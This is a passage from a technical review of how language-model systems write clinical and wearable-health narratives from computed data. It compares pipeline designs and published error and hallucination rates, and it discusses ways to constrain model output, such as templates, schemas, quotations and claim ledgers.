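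Finally, the Insight Narrator rewrites each insight in two parts: a factual description, such as "earlier bedtime", and what it implies about the patient, such as "shifting sleeping patterns". The second part is probably the riskiest feature of the design, because none of the five types of finding contains an implication and the model has to supply one from general knowledge. "Shifting sleeping patterns" is harmless because it only restates the fact more broadly. For the invented patient, the model might write "worsening insomnia", which is a much stronger claim. The dashboard prints the implication in bold to speed up reading, so a clinician in a hurry may read it and skip the fact.

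Summaries of clinical trials have a similar weakness. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 source-summary pairs from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The models did fairly well on statistics, averaging 2.73, but averaged only 1.55 on unsupported claims, their most serious problem.

Sensor data may also be too weak to support implications about mental health. In *BALMS*, Wu, Pillai and colleagues (2026) had language models predict people's own ratings of mood, stress or anxiety from sensor data, including the GLOBEM data behind MIND's simulated patients. On GLOBEM's anxiety scale, which runs from 0 to 6, predicting the average gave a mean error of 0.80 points, and none of the 40 combinations of model, method and prompt did better. The strongest model tested was Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer models might do better.

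Two clinicians reviewed batches of MIND's output for diagnostic claims, readability and connection to the data. One of them objected to "Sleep disturbances co-occur with high negative affect and digital rumination" and asked for more descriptive wording. The team then favoured sentences that name the measures, such as variable bedtimes and awakenings. Their improved example still interprets the data, because it concludes that these "indicate fluctuating sleep quality". The reviewers also found insights with no clear basis in the raw data, so the team tightened its selection of measures. The review ended when both clinicians agreed on the content. Zou and colleagues report no error counts, so the rate of unfaithful insights is unknown.

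### Tracing an insight to its findings

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can shift the meaning of an insight or a finding. Their main safeguard is traceability. Each synthesizer must output the insight together with the findings it used, and MIND stores them as a pair.

A sentence can link to real findings that don't support it. The faulty sentence, for example, could link to the drop in average sleep and to a high depression score. Both findings would be correct and the charts would match them, but they would support only the 5.8-hour average and the low mood, not the steady decline or the cause. The model that wrote the insight also chose the evidence for it, so the list may omit a finding that contradicts the insight. The final rewrite happens after the synthesizer has paired the insight with its findings, so "lower" could become "worsening" while the linked findings stay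 the same.

The links are still useful because they let a clinician compare one sentence with a few findings instead of seventeen series. The clinician could quickly rule out "steadily worsening" by looking at a chart of the twelve nights. The links also help developers locate errors. If the linked findings are correct and the insight is wrong, the error is in the synthesis or the rewriting.

### A full template that the model only rewrites

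Developers can greatly limit the model's role by having code write the whole text first. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, used this method to create clinical notes about children with suspected appendicitis. They needed the notes to test a system that reads them, but their data from two German hospitals came as tables. Code put each child's values into a fixed first-person template that covered every available variable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, then rewrote the text to sound natural. Its instructions were to preserve every clinical detail and add no diagnosis or commentary.

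Bateni and Abdolali checked 31 of the rewritten notes against the original tables, about 20 features in each. They found 21 errors in roughly 620 checks, or 3.4%. The notes omitted ten features, contradicted the table on seven, made three vaguer and reported one missing value as zero. That last error would be serious for a blood marker of inflammation, because it would turn a missing result into evidence against appendicitis. More than half of the notes, 17 of 31, had at least one error. At the second hospital, there were five errors in about 170 checks, spread over three of ten notes.

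Almost half of the errors at the first hospital were omissions, which the prompt forbade, so the model was in effect still selecting content. The published example of a rewritten note also gives "7.7 white blood cells per microliter", but the paper's unit elsewhere is a billion cells per litre, so the count should be 7,700 per microlitre. This mistake may come from the template. The note also describes rebound tenderness, which is pain when the examiner releases the pressure, as tenderness "when I pressed".

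These notes served only as test input, and no clinician relied on them. In the full system, a language model extracts the features from a note and a separately trained classifier estimates the risk of appendicitis. The system missed 2 of 86 cases at the first hospital, while the same Llama model working alone missed 21. At the second hospital, the system missed 15 of 230 cases and the model alone missed 57, but the system raised more false alarms. This comparison supports leaving the prediction to a separate program, but it did not test the text that clinicians would read. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the model writes only the connecting prose around fixed claims.

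### Measurements in the prompt, rules on the output

*Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype for wound care that lets the model write freely but gives it the patient's current measurements. When a clinician asks about a patient, code finds the most recent visit and inserts the wound's size, tissue percentages and latest nursing notes into the prompt, with an instruction to give these priority over any older notes the system retrieves. After the model answers, one set of rules assigns a risk level based on keywords, such as "pus" for high risk. Another set replaces any answer that contains a banned phrase with a safety alert.

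The lookup should help keep the model from presenting an old wound size as current. However, the latest record isn't always representative, and the same method would give the model the invented patient's 4.1-hour night as her current sleep.

The output rules check for dangerous content rather than faithfulness. The phrase filter can block an unauthorised dosage instruction, but it wouldn't catch a wrong wound size. The phrase "no pus or odor" contains two high-risk keywords, and Quadri and colleagues describe no handling of negation. Their system also replaces missing numbers with 0.0 when it loads the records, so an unrecorded wound area could look like a healed wound, and an unrecorded pain score could look like no pain.

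For questions about groups of patients, a language model writes code and the system runs it on the records. But the system first checks each question for a patient number and sends any question that has one to the text-writing route. A question about one patient's average wound area would therefore reach the model without any code to calculate the average.

Quadri and colleagues tried representative questions on de-identified records to confirm that each part worked. They conclude that the design eliminates drift from the patient's record, but report no error rates and no comparison with a simpler system. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) describes a better kind of test for a similar design, in which physicians blindly rated health summaries that Gemini 3 Flash wrote from computed wearable statistics and model predictions.

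### Agents that write their own analysis

MIND's rules can find only the kinds of pattern its developers chose in advance. An *agent*, a language model that can take actions such as running code, can analyse the data in other ways. *GLOSS* (Choube, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of GPT-4o agents to answer free-form questions about raw phone and watch data. One agent makes a plan, another requests data and a third writes and runs the code. Others put the results into words and decide whether more data are needed, for up to five rounds. The system then gives its answer in the format the user requested.

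Seven researchers wrote 122 test questions, and the team asked GLOSS each question about two participants. The first author hand-wrote code to check the results for a sample of 60 questions with definite answers. GLOSS was right about 88% of the time, compared with 29% for a system in which the model read retrieved data as text. But the check accepted whatever method GLOSS had used. When the team ran 210 questions three times each, GLOSS gave the same answer every time for only 66% of them. When asked which day someone had the highest mobility, it used step counts on one run and distances between GPS positions on another.

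For the invented patient, an agent might compare the averages before and after the visit on one run, then fit a straight line through all twelve nights on the next and report "steadily worsening". Fixed rules at least keep the method the same from one visit to the next.

Running code improves the arithmetic on harder questions. *Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (2024) reports 84% accuracy for PHIA, an agent that runs code, and 22% for a model that worked from text alone. Access to Python raised GPT-5.4's score on *WearableQA* from 51% to 71%. The advantage can almost disappear on simpler tasks. In *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026), a query agent scored 98.3% on 1,500 exact-value questions, while a model without one scored 97.9%.

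Better arithmetic doesn't necessarily lead to better interpretation. When Wu and colleagues ran PHIA with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the GLOBEM anxiety ratings, its mean error was 1.27 to 1.41 points, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.81 to 0.83 when the same model read the data directly. PHIA did better on stress ratings from another dataset, where its lowest error (0.45) was slightly below the error from predicting the average (0.48).

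Newer systems differ in how much of the analysis they leave to the model. *PULSE* (2026) restricts its agents to purpose-built analysis tools, which makes the results easier to reproduce but limits what the agents can examine. In *OAK-Mind* (2026), language models identify changes directly from the daily values. Each area of behaviour has its own agent, another agent combines their results, and another rates the symptoms.

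### Who decides what

In MIND, rules produce many of the numbers, but language models make most of the later decisions. For comparison, the table includes BT-45, the neonatal system, which predates language models.

| Design | Numbers | Selection | Interpretation | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT-45 | Rules | Rules | Rules | Rules |
| Appendicitis notes | Patient table | Template includes every available variable, but the model drops some | Prompt forbids it | Template, then language model |
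| MIND | Rules, plus a lookup script for readings that the model chooses | Language models, after a filter for significance | Language model | Templates for the findings, then language models |
| Medi-Gemma (questions about one patient) | Code looks up the latest visit | Code chooses the inserted measurements, and the language model chooses what to mention | Language model, with keyword rules for the risk level | Language model, with a filter for banned phrases |
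| GLOSS | Code that a language model writes | Language models | Language models | Language models |

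## How narratives depart from the data, and how often

A language model can misreport findings in many ways when it selects, connects and rewords them. The examples in this table all describe the invented patient's twelve nights of sleep.

| Error | Example | What the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Her sleep averaged 5.3 hours after the visit. | The average was 5.8 hours. |
| Wrong date or entity | Her sleep dipped to 4.1 hours on night 10. | The dip came on night 12. |
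| Reversed direction | Her average sleep rose from 5.8 to 7.3 hours. | It fell from 7.3 to 5.8 hours. |
| Invented trend | Her sleep is steadily worsening. | The trend test found no trend after the visit. |
| Lost condition or scope | She sleeps 5.8 hours a night. | 5.8 hours is an average over six nights, and five of them were longer. |
| Excess certainty | She definitely slept only 4.1 hours on night 12. | The watch recorded 4.1 hours, but it may have stopped early. |
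| Invented cause | Poor sleep is driving her low mood. | Sleep durations can't show what affects her mood. |
| Unsupported diagnosis | She has insomnia. | Short nights have many explanations, including going to bed late by choice. |
| Wrong urgency | Her sleep needs urgent review. | None of the rules rates urgency. |
| Omission | Her sleep averaged 5.8 hours after the visit. | It averaged 7.3 hours before, so it fell. |

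Several of these errors have appeared in tests on clinical text. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwan whose model, during development, sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The team stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the readings directly. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers reports on the removal of clots from brain arteries. Four small models had hallucination rates of 23–25%, and about three quarters of those errors were wrong entities, either the wrong side or the wrong reopened vessel.

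In one of the emergency department summaries examined in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 reported a positive result on an eye-movement test for dizzy patients when the result was negative. In an example from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model added a decline and invented a cause, like the faulty sentence about sleep. It wrote that a diabetes drug had been increased "due to worsening control", but the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test was still outstanding.

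### Published error schemes

*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) presents a widely used scheme for marking errors in generated text and tests it on computer-written basketball reports. Annotators label each error as an incorrect number, an incorrect name, an incorrect word, a context error, a statement they can't check, or "other". Days of the week count as names, so a wrong date is often a name error. "Rose" for "fell" is an incorrect word, and so is "steadily worsening" if the data don't show it. A context error is a phrase that leads the reader to a false conclusion because of the surrounding text. "Her mood is low after six short nights" could be one, because it hints that the short nights caused the low mood. The scheme has no category for omissions, because annotators mark only what is in the text.

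Medical schemes put more weight on how an error could affect a patient. Williams and colleagues counted omissions, *inaccuracies* (which contradict the source) and *hallucinations* (which add something for which the source has no correct value). Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used "hallucination" for both contradictions and additions, and split them into fabrications, negations, contextual errors and errors of causality. They also labelled an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

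The reported hallucination rate therefore depends on the choice of scheme. Asgari and colleagues count a sentence that denies a symptom the patient reported as a hallucination, while Williams and colleagues count it as an inaccuracy.

### The faulty sentence, claim by claim

In the sentence "Sleep is steadily worsening, averaging 5.8 hours, and is driving her low mood," the average is correct, but the trend and the causal claim are wrong. The trend is much easier to check than the causal claim.

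"Steadily worsening" contradicts the trend finding, so Williams and colleagues would class it as an inaccuracy. A program could detect it by comparing the phrase with the finding.

"Driving her low mood" is harder to check because no finding covers it. Even a finding that her sleep and mood changed in the same weeks would not show that short sleep caused the low mood, since low mood can also shorten sleep, and a third factor, such as a bereavement, can affect both. The phrase counts as a hallucination in the scheme of Williams and colleagues and as a causality error in that of Asgari and colleagues.

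The sentence also shows that error rates are hard to compare because they depend on what is counted. All of its numbers are right, so its numerical accuracy is 100%. Two of its three main claims are unsupported, which is an error rate of 67%. If the other 19 sentences in the narrative were faithful, 5% of sentences would contain an error. A researcher who counted whole narratives would record this one as faulty, which is an error rate of 100%.

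### Text written from structured records

The task in *Faithful by Design* is fairly close to that of a pipeline like MIND, because the models summarized structured records. Each of the 200 records described a completed clinical trial in seven fields, including the number of participants, the planned outcomes and the results. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote separate summaries of every trial for healthcare providers, patients and payers, for a total of 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. The prompt required them to use only the record and to acknowledge missing data.

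Each of the 51 annotated outputs received a 3 for full faithfulness, a 2 for a minor issue or a 1 for a clear violation, so the average scores limit how many outputs can have been faulty. Unsupported claims averaged 1.55, which means that between 23 and 37 outputs must have received the lowest score. Statistical integrity, which covers statements about significance and confidence intervals, averaged 2.73, so only 7 to 14 outputs can have had any fault there.

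Numerical problems were more common than the statistical score suggests. Factual accuracy, which covers effect sizes, percentages and p-values, averaged 2.29, so at least 18 of the 51 outputs had some numerical problem, even though the prompt contained the correct results. Selective reporting averaged 2.71, and the outputs showed some tendency to favour positive results. The three models had similar patterns of scores, but with about 17 outputs each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

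The trial summaries probably contained more unsupported claims than a plain rewrite would, because the models had to explain a trial to a particular audience. The rewritten appendicitis notes had errors in only 3.4% of the features checked, but that task didn't require Llama to persuade an audience or interpret anything. MIND's insights, which pair a fact with its implication, are closer to the trial summaries in this respect.

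### Summaries of notes and consultations

Most published hallucination rates are for summaries of free text. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of these summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which the rates ranged from 1.47% (Asgari and colleagues) to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analysed the risk to patients.

In a large recent evaluation across seven hospitals, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied a summary tool built into the Epic record system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes their preprint.

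| Study | Source | Model or tool | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 25 mock primary care consultations, each summarised under 18 set-ups | GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1.47% of 12,999 sentences |
| Williams and colleagues | Doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco | GPT-4, June 2023 version | 42% of 100 summaries |
| Bodanki and colleagues, as reported by Yesil Science | Records of hospital encounters | Epic's built-in tool | 11.79% of 40,452 separate facts |

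Much of the thirtyfold gap between the first two rates arises because one is a share of sentences and the other a share of documents. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes. If each had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have contained one, the same share as in the emergency study. The true share was at most about 36%, because one set-up produced 54 of the hallucinations in 25 notes. The Epic tool's summaries averaged about 60 facts, so a rate of 11.79% means roughly seven flagged facts per summary.

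The three studies also differ in who did the checking. Asgari and colleagues, who were testing prompts for their own product, recruited 50 doctors. Two of them checked each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Two emergency medicine residents checked each of the San Francisco summaries. For the Epic tool, an automated detector did most of the checking. Physicians validated the detector on five summaries containing 295 facts and disagreed with it on about 3% of the facts. If that disagreement rate held across all the summaries and every disagreement went the same way, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%.

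Some of the errors came from the test conditions. Of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues categorised in GPT-4's summaries, 15 filled gaps that de-identification had left in the notes. In the study's most dangerous error, GPT-4 filled one of these gaps with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. A hospital's own records would not have those gaps, but they would have others, such as missing test results or nights when the patient didn't wear her watch.

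### Omissions and severity

Omissions were at least as common as hallucinations in both GPT-4 studies. Of the emergency summaries, 47% had omissions, most often of physical examination findings, and only 33% had no errors of any kind. Asgari and colleagues found that the notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences, or 3.45% of all the sentences in the transcripts. Since transcripts also contain greetings and repetition, the share of clinically relevant sentences omitted must be higher.

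Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of omissions, and concluded that hallucinations were more likely to cause harm. That holds for individual errors, but omissions were much more common overall. There were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a team that worked only on hallucinations would leave most of the major errors in place.

An emergency physician rated the potential harm of the San Francisco errors on a scale from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more: the invented stroke, an omitted stroke alert, and an omitted eye pressure measurement. The low average suggests that most errors had little potential for harm, but a sample of 100 visits is too small to estimate reliably how often dangerous ones occur.

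Clinicians make mistakes in these documents too. Earlier research cited by Asgari and colleagues found that human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. Their own totals work out to 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per AI-written note, though different annotators and definitions make the comparison rough. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. But reviewers of 100 admissions at NYU Langone, a New York health system, flagged more inaccuracies in AI drafts than in physicians' drafts, though they rated the AI drafts as more complete, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

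### Newer models

Published error rates often come from models much older than those now available. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* appeared in 2026 but tests the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of input and output combined. Newer models no longer have many of that version's limits.

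Hallucination rates can also differ greatly between models from the same period, so a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to another. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had physicians annotate answers about 20 published hospital cases. When asked to put clinical events in order, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 24.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 0.5%, although both models date from 2024.

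In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital physicians used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft summaries of patients' stays. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the drafts had low potential for harm. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the pilot covered 384 discharges and that missing details were the main remaining concern.

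Newer models don't improve on every test. Respan, a software vendor, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a false detail in a clinical prompt and counted how often the model repeated or elaborated on it. GPT-5 did so in 65% of cases and GPT-4o in 53%. This weakness would matter in a rule-based pipeline whenever a finding is wrong. If the watch's battery died on night 12, for example, the 4.1-hour reading would be a false detail in the prompt, and a model that accepted it might go on to explain it.

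### From free text to computed findings

These rates apply only partly to narratives written from computed findings. The emergency notes were about 800 words long, and GPT-4 had to find each fact, work out whether it was still current, and condense the note to about 235 words. It sometimes reported an interim plan as the final one. A model that receives a template sentence with both averages and both periods does not have to search for them, so wrong dates and mixed-up plans should be rarer.

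However, invented causes and diagnoses may be more common in narratives written from sleep findings. These findings lack the doctor's diagnosis and reasoning, which a model can usually copy from an emergency note. The scores in *Faithful by Design* fit this, since the models were much better at conveying the statistics than at avoiding additions.

Separating fact extraction from writing doesn't reduce errors by itself. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list the facts in a transcript before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from four to 25 in 25 notes, and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with a structured prompt without that step. MIND avoids some of this risk because code computes most of its findings, but its repeated rewriting adds some back.

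Suppose a dashboard shows twelve separate statements and errors occur independently. The chance that at least one statement is unsupported is 16% at the published error rate of 1.47% per statement, and 78% at the published rate of 11.79%. A hospital can narrow this wide range only by checking a sample of its own narratives against its own findings.

### How much inference to allow

Any such check has to define what counts as an error. A model that writes a *SOAP note*, a visit note divided into subjective, objective, assessment and plan sections, often has to state what the doctor left unsaid. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the definition of an error affects the error rate. A language model wrote SOAP notes from 100 consultation transcripts, and a language model judge decided whether each claim had support.

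The first prompt told the judge to flag every claim that was not explicitly in the transcript, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The second prompt told it to also accept paraphrases, medical synonyms and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

Vachhani and colleagues sort claims into five tiers. Direct statements, paraphrases and reasonable inferences count as supported, while baseless additions and contradictions count as hallucinations. In their main example, a patient has burning stomach pain after months of daily ibuprofen. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and tests for ulcer-causing bacteria, but never says "peptic ulcer disease". The note includes that diagnosis, which the strict judge flags and the lenient judge accepts.

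There is a good case for the lenient standard. Diagnosing the symptoms is a large part of an assessment's purpose, and a note without a diagnosis would be less useful to the next doctor. The example note also specifies treatment without penicillin. The doctor never said this, but the patient is allergic to penicillin and the standard treatment contains a related drug, so the inference protects the patient. If developers tuned their models to lower the strict rate, they might remove this kind of content.

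Allowing inference doesn't explain the whole fall from 35% to 9%, though. Some of the strict judge's flags were mistakes about synonyms, which can be corrected without clinical reasoning. It rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and it rejected the drug name lisinopril because the transcript used the brand name Zestril. The second judge also had access to a medical knowledge base and looked for evidence in every section of the note. Because Vachhani and colleagues made all these changes together, their results don't show how much of the drop came from allowing inference.

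The judge's agreement with human annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks. The judge and the annotators could both average about 10% while flagging quite different claims. A judge that missed a dangerous fabrication and flagged a harmless phrase would have the same average as one that did the opposite.

The example note contains some of the best evidence for a stricter standard. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years. The note records "a 15 pack-year history", which means fifteen years at a pack a day, but he never said how much he smoked. At two packs a day, the figure would be 30. The note also lists "Peptic ulcer disease" (PUD) without qualification, before any test result, although the paper's scheme gives "Likely PUD" as its example of an acceptable inference. A later reader can't tell that a language model supplied the diagnosis or that the doctor was still investigating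 it.

Reasonable inference is also hard to define consistently. The lenient judge accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because it matches treatment guidelines, even though the doctor hadn't mentioned a referral. Williams and colleagues counted unmentioned follow-up plans as hallucinations, and half of the 48 they categorised concerned follow-up or advice on when to return. The lenient judge would presumably accept some of those as standard care, but an invented appointment with a neurologist should fail under either standard.

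For narratives about sensor data, the strict standard is the better default. A SOAP note tries to reconstruct the reasoning of a doctor who examined the patient and will sign the note, but twelve sleep durations have no such reasoning behind them. A lenient judge could well accept "driving her low mood", because many clinicians would suspect a link, and would then count one error in the sentence instead of two. MIND also risks circularity because it reads earlier clinical notes to decide what to examine. If a clinician copied "insomnia" from a card into her notes, the system could treat it at the next visit as something a clinician had established.

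A strict standard should still accept paraphrases and arithmetic. "She has slept about an hour and a half less per night" appears nowhere in the findings, but it follows from 7.3 and 5.8 hours by subtraction, and flagging it would waste the clinician's time. A workable rule is to count any cause, diagnosis or recommendation as unsupported unless a finding or a clinician's note contains it. Teams that want the model to interpret the data could report those statements as a separate category, so that a change in the standard isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

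### Errors of cause and time

Physician audits suggest that claims about cause and timing deserve the most attention. Kim and colleagues report that 64–72% of the hallucinations remaining in their tests came from faulty reasoning about cause or timing. Both errors in the faulty sentence are also of this kind.

The detailed examples are mostly about time. When asked to order the events in a case, a model sometimes treated simultaneous events as sequential. It also left out dates and landmark events, including a patient's history of oxycodone and cocaine use in a case of opioid addiction. The cases were long, difficult ones that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching, so errors may be more frequent in them than in routine records.

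Asgari and colleagues found a much smaller share of causal errors, at 10% of hallucinations. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Kim and colleagues asked models to identify temporal relationships and explain what laboratory results meant, which requires reasoning about time and cause. Asgari and colleagues asked for a record of what was said, and at least one of their prompts forbade the model to add causes. Their scheme also has no separate category for timing errors, so they may have counted some of these as fabrications or contextual errors.

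Rules can do much of the temporal analysis, which provides computed answers to check the narrative against, but there is usually no computed answer for a causal claim about one patient.

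## Limiting what the model may write

Developers can prevent some of these errors by limiting in advance what the model can decide. This table lists the limits from loosest to tightest, each with an error about the invented patient that it would still allow.

| Limit | What it controls | Error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Nothing directly, since the model may ignore them | Any |
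| Required output structure | The fields and their formats | A "trend" field that contains "steadily worsening" |
| Citations to the evidence | Whether each statement comes with a source | "Poor sleep is driving her low mood", with her correct average cited beside it |
| Template with blanks | The fixed wording, the values or both | "Her sleep fell from 7.6 to 4.1 hours", which compares her best night with her worst |
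| Claims fixed before writing | Findings, numbers, directions and strength of wording | A connecting sentence that hints at a cause |

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest limit to apply is an instruction such as "use only the findings provided and do not suggest causes." *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber, 2026) tested such instructions on 500 artificial menstrual health records with fields such as cycle phase, sleep and resting heart rate. GPT-4o and two smaller models summarised each record for the patient, with and without the instructions, and an automatic classifier judged whether each claim followed from the record. The instructions reduced the average share of unsupported claims from 24.2% to 18.8%.

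With the rules, GPT-4o left out 19.5% of the important fields, down from 21.9%, but Phi-4-mini, the smallest model, left out slightly more than before. The rules also made the summaries harder to read and a little more alarming in tone. These figures are rough because nobody compared the classifier's decisions with human ones.

*NEURON* (2026) reports that the model in a clinical explanation system also kept adding outside information despite explicit rules against it. Instructions are still worth including because they take almost no effort to add and prevent some errors.

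### A required output structure

*Constrained decoding* enforces an output format rather than requesting it in the prompt. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each one accepts. As the model writes, the software blocks any token that would break the schema, so another program can always read the result.

Output that fits a schema can still have the wrong content. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave 14 tasks to five small models. Constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from between 78.6% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for every model. Accuracy also improved, partly because the models wrote prices as numbers instead of text. But on a task that required both a web search and an email, the schema allowed the smallest model to leave out the email. Another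 model included an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Larger models should misunderstand such tasks less often, but a strict schema can cause errors of its own. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that accuracy sometimes fell when models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic extracted data in the providers' structured-output modes. This may be because a strict schema makes a model fill in difficult fields that it could otherwise skip. In a clinical narrative, a required "cause" field would encourage the model to invent one. A direction field that accepts only "increase", "decrease" or "no clear change" would be more useful. It would keep "steadily worsening" out of that field, although the model could still choose the wrong option.

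### Quotations as evidence

MIND's models must list the findings behind each insight. A stricter system makes the model quote its source word for word, so that code can check that the quotation is real. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines, requiring an exact quotation for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 5 provided one for 98.0% of the sentences that made a claim, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. A language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and it agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70.

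In a typical failure, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, but the passage it quoted did not mention 12 weeks. Such details were often elsewhere in the guideline. When the judge searched all the sections the model had read, the share of fully supported sentences rose to 85.1%, so most of these failures came from incomplete quoting, not invention. More seriously, the judge found 40 sentences in which Claude Opus 5 overstated the strength of what it quoted and five in which it presented an association as a cause.

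A clinician still has to compare each sentence with its quotation. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers often treat the presence of a citation as proof.

### Blanks that code fills

Citations still leave the model to write the numbers, but a template lets code insert them. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) has the model write the template itself, with field names where the values should go, such as "Her sleep averaged *mean_after* hours". Code then replaces each name with the value from the data. In a check of 20 basketball summaries, more than 99% of the field names were correct for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Readers also verified the text about 20% faster when each value linked to its source. But the model can still choose the wrong field, or write "steadily worsening" without using a field.

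In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes checking each number when it is displayed. The model attaches the identifier of a stored result to each number, and the interface marks the number as verified only if it matches that result under a set rule, such as exact equality or rounding. Solatorio proves that a number that fails the rule can't be marked, but the proof doesn't cover the surrounding words. In "Sleep is steadily worsening, averaging 5.8 hours", the 5.8 would be marked if it matched the stored average, and a hurried reader might think the whole sentence had been verified.

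A *hybrid template* fixes the sentences as well. The model only selects which values and list entries go into the blanks, and code prints the result. Zou and colleagues use such templates for extremes and differences. The model can't change the wording, but its selections still determine what is reported.

### Which decisions to keep in code

In *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, Cheng, Han and Sun (2026) measured what happens when a model takes over individual decisions from code. They work at Eight Sleep, a sleep technology company, and their system writes short insights for users from wearable data. Code compares the night with the user's baseline, picks the measure to report, decides which explanations the user's logs allow, and puts the results into a compact prompt. A model then writes the text.

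The test of the system covered 280 nights of data from 20 users and used six models. When code did the analysis, 0.7% of the numbers in the text were wrong on average. When the model did everything from a single prompt with rules and examples, between 3.4% and 38.9% were wrong, depending on the model. The prompt also included the rule for choosing a measure, but 68.6% of the insights broke it.

The team then gave one step at a time to the model and kept the others in code.

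| Step given to the model | Main effect, averaged over six models |
|---|---|
| Comparing the night with the baseline | 16.9% of numbers wrong |
| Choosing the measure to report | 65.8% of insights broke the selection rule |
| Deciding which explanations the logs allow | 24.5% of insights gave an unsupported explanation |
| Packing the findings for the writer | 4.8% of numbers wrong, 10.7% of insights with an unsupported explanation |

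Unsupported explanations are the closest match to "driving her low mood", and using a more capable model did not prevent them. When the models decided which explanations to allow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest error rate (43.6%) and GPT-5 nano the lowest (10.3%). The errors from packing are perhaps more surprising, because code had already computed the findings correctly and a model introduced errors just by restating them for the writer. This is a reason to worry about MIND's repeated rewriting.

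This study used the company's own rules as the standard, so a model that chose a more useful measure than the rules did would count as wrong. An explanation counts as supported if the user's logs contain evidence for it, so a late coffee could count as a supported explanation even if the user lost no sleep because of it.

### Claims fixed before writing

*Provenance Before Prose*, by Fan, Li and colleagues, describes *claim-locked reporting*, which settles the content of a statistical report before the model writes anything. It works as follows:

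1. An *evidence record* holds results that statistical code has already computed.
2. A *claim builder* turns the results into claims. It creates a claim only if every required part points to something in the record, so it can't create a causal claim without a result to support it.
3. A *claim ledger* stores each claim with a standard text, its source, its numbers, its direction and the strongest wording allowed.
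4. A *risk auditor* compares each claim with a fixed list of known problems, such as an exploratory result that a writer might present as firm. It can flag a claim but not edit it.
5. A *policy controller* acts on the flags. It can weaken the permitted wording or block a claim entirely, but it can never strengthen one. It also prepares instructions for the writer.
6. A *deterministic renderer*, which is ordinary code, prints the numbers, tables and directions from the ledger.
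7. A language model writes short connecting paragraphs. If it leaves out a required section, the system produces no report.

A ledger entry can be larger than a single true-or-false statement. It can hold several numbers and a caveat that must appear together.

The method is weakest at the last step, where the controller restricts the model through written instructions. The connecting paragraphs can therefore contain the same kinds of errors as any other prompted text.

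### From 10,041 differences to eight

The main example comes from functional MRI, which records brain activity over time. Fan and colleagues compared 248 people with obesity to 180 people of normal weight. They divided the brain into 246 regions and measured how closely activity rose and fell together in each of the 30,135 pairs of regions. The groups differed significantly in 10,041 pairs, a third of the total, even after the team corrected for the number of tests. When they added body mass index (BMI) to the analysis, only eight differences remained.

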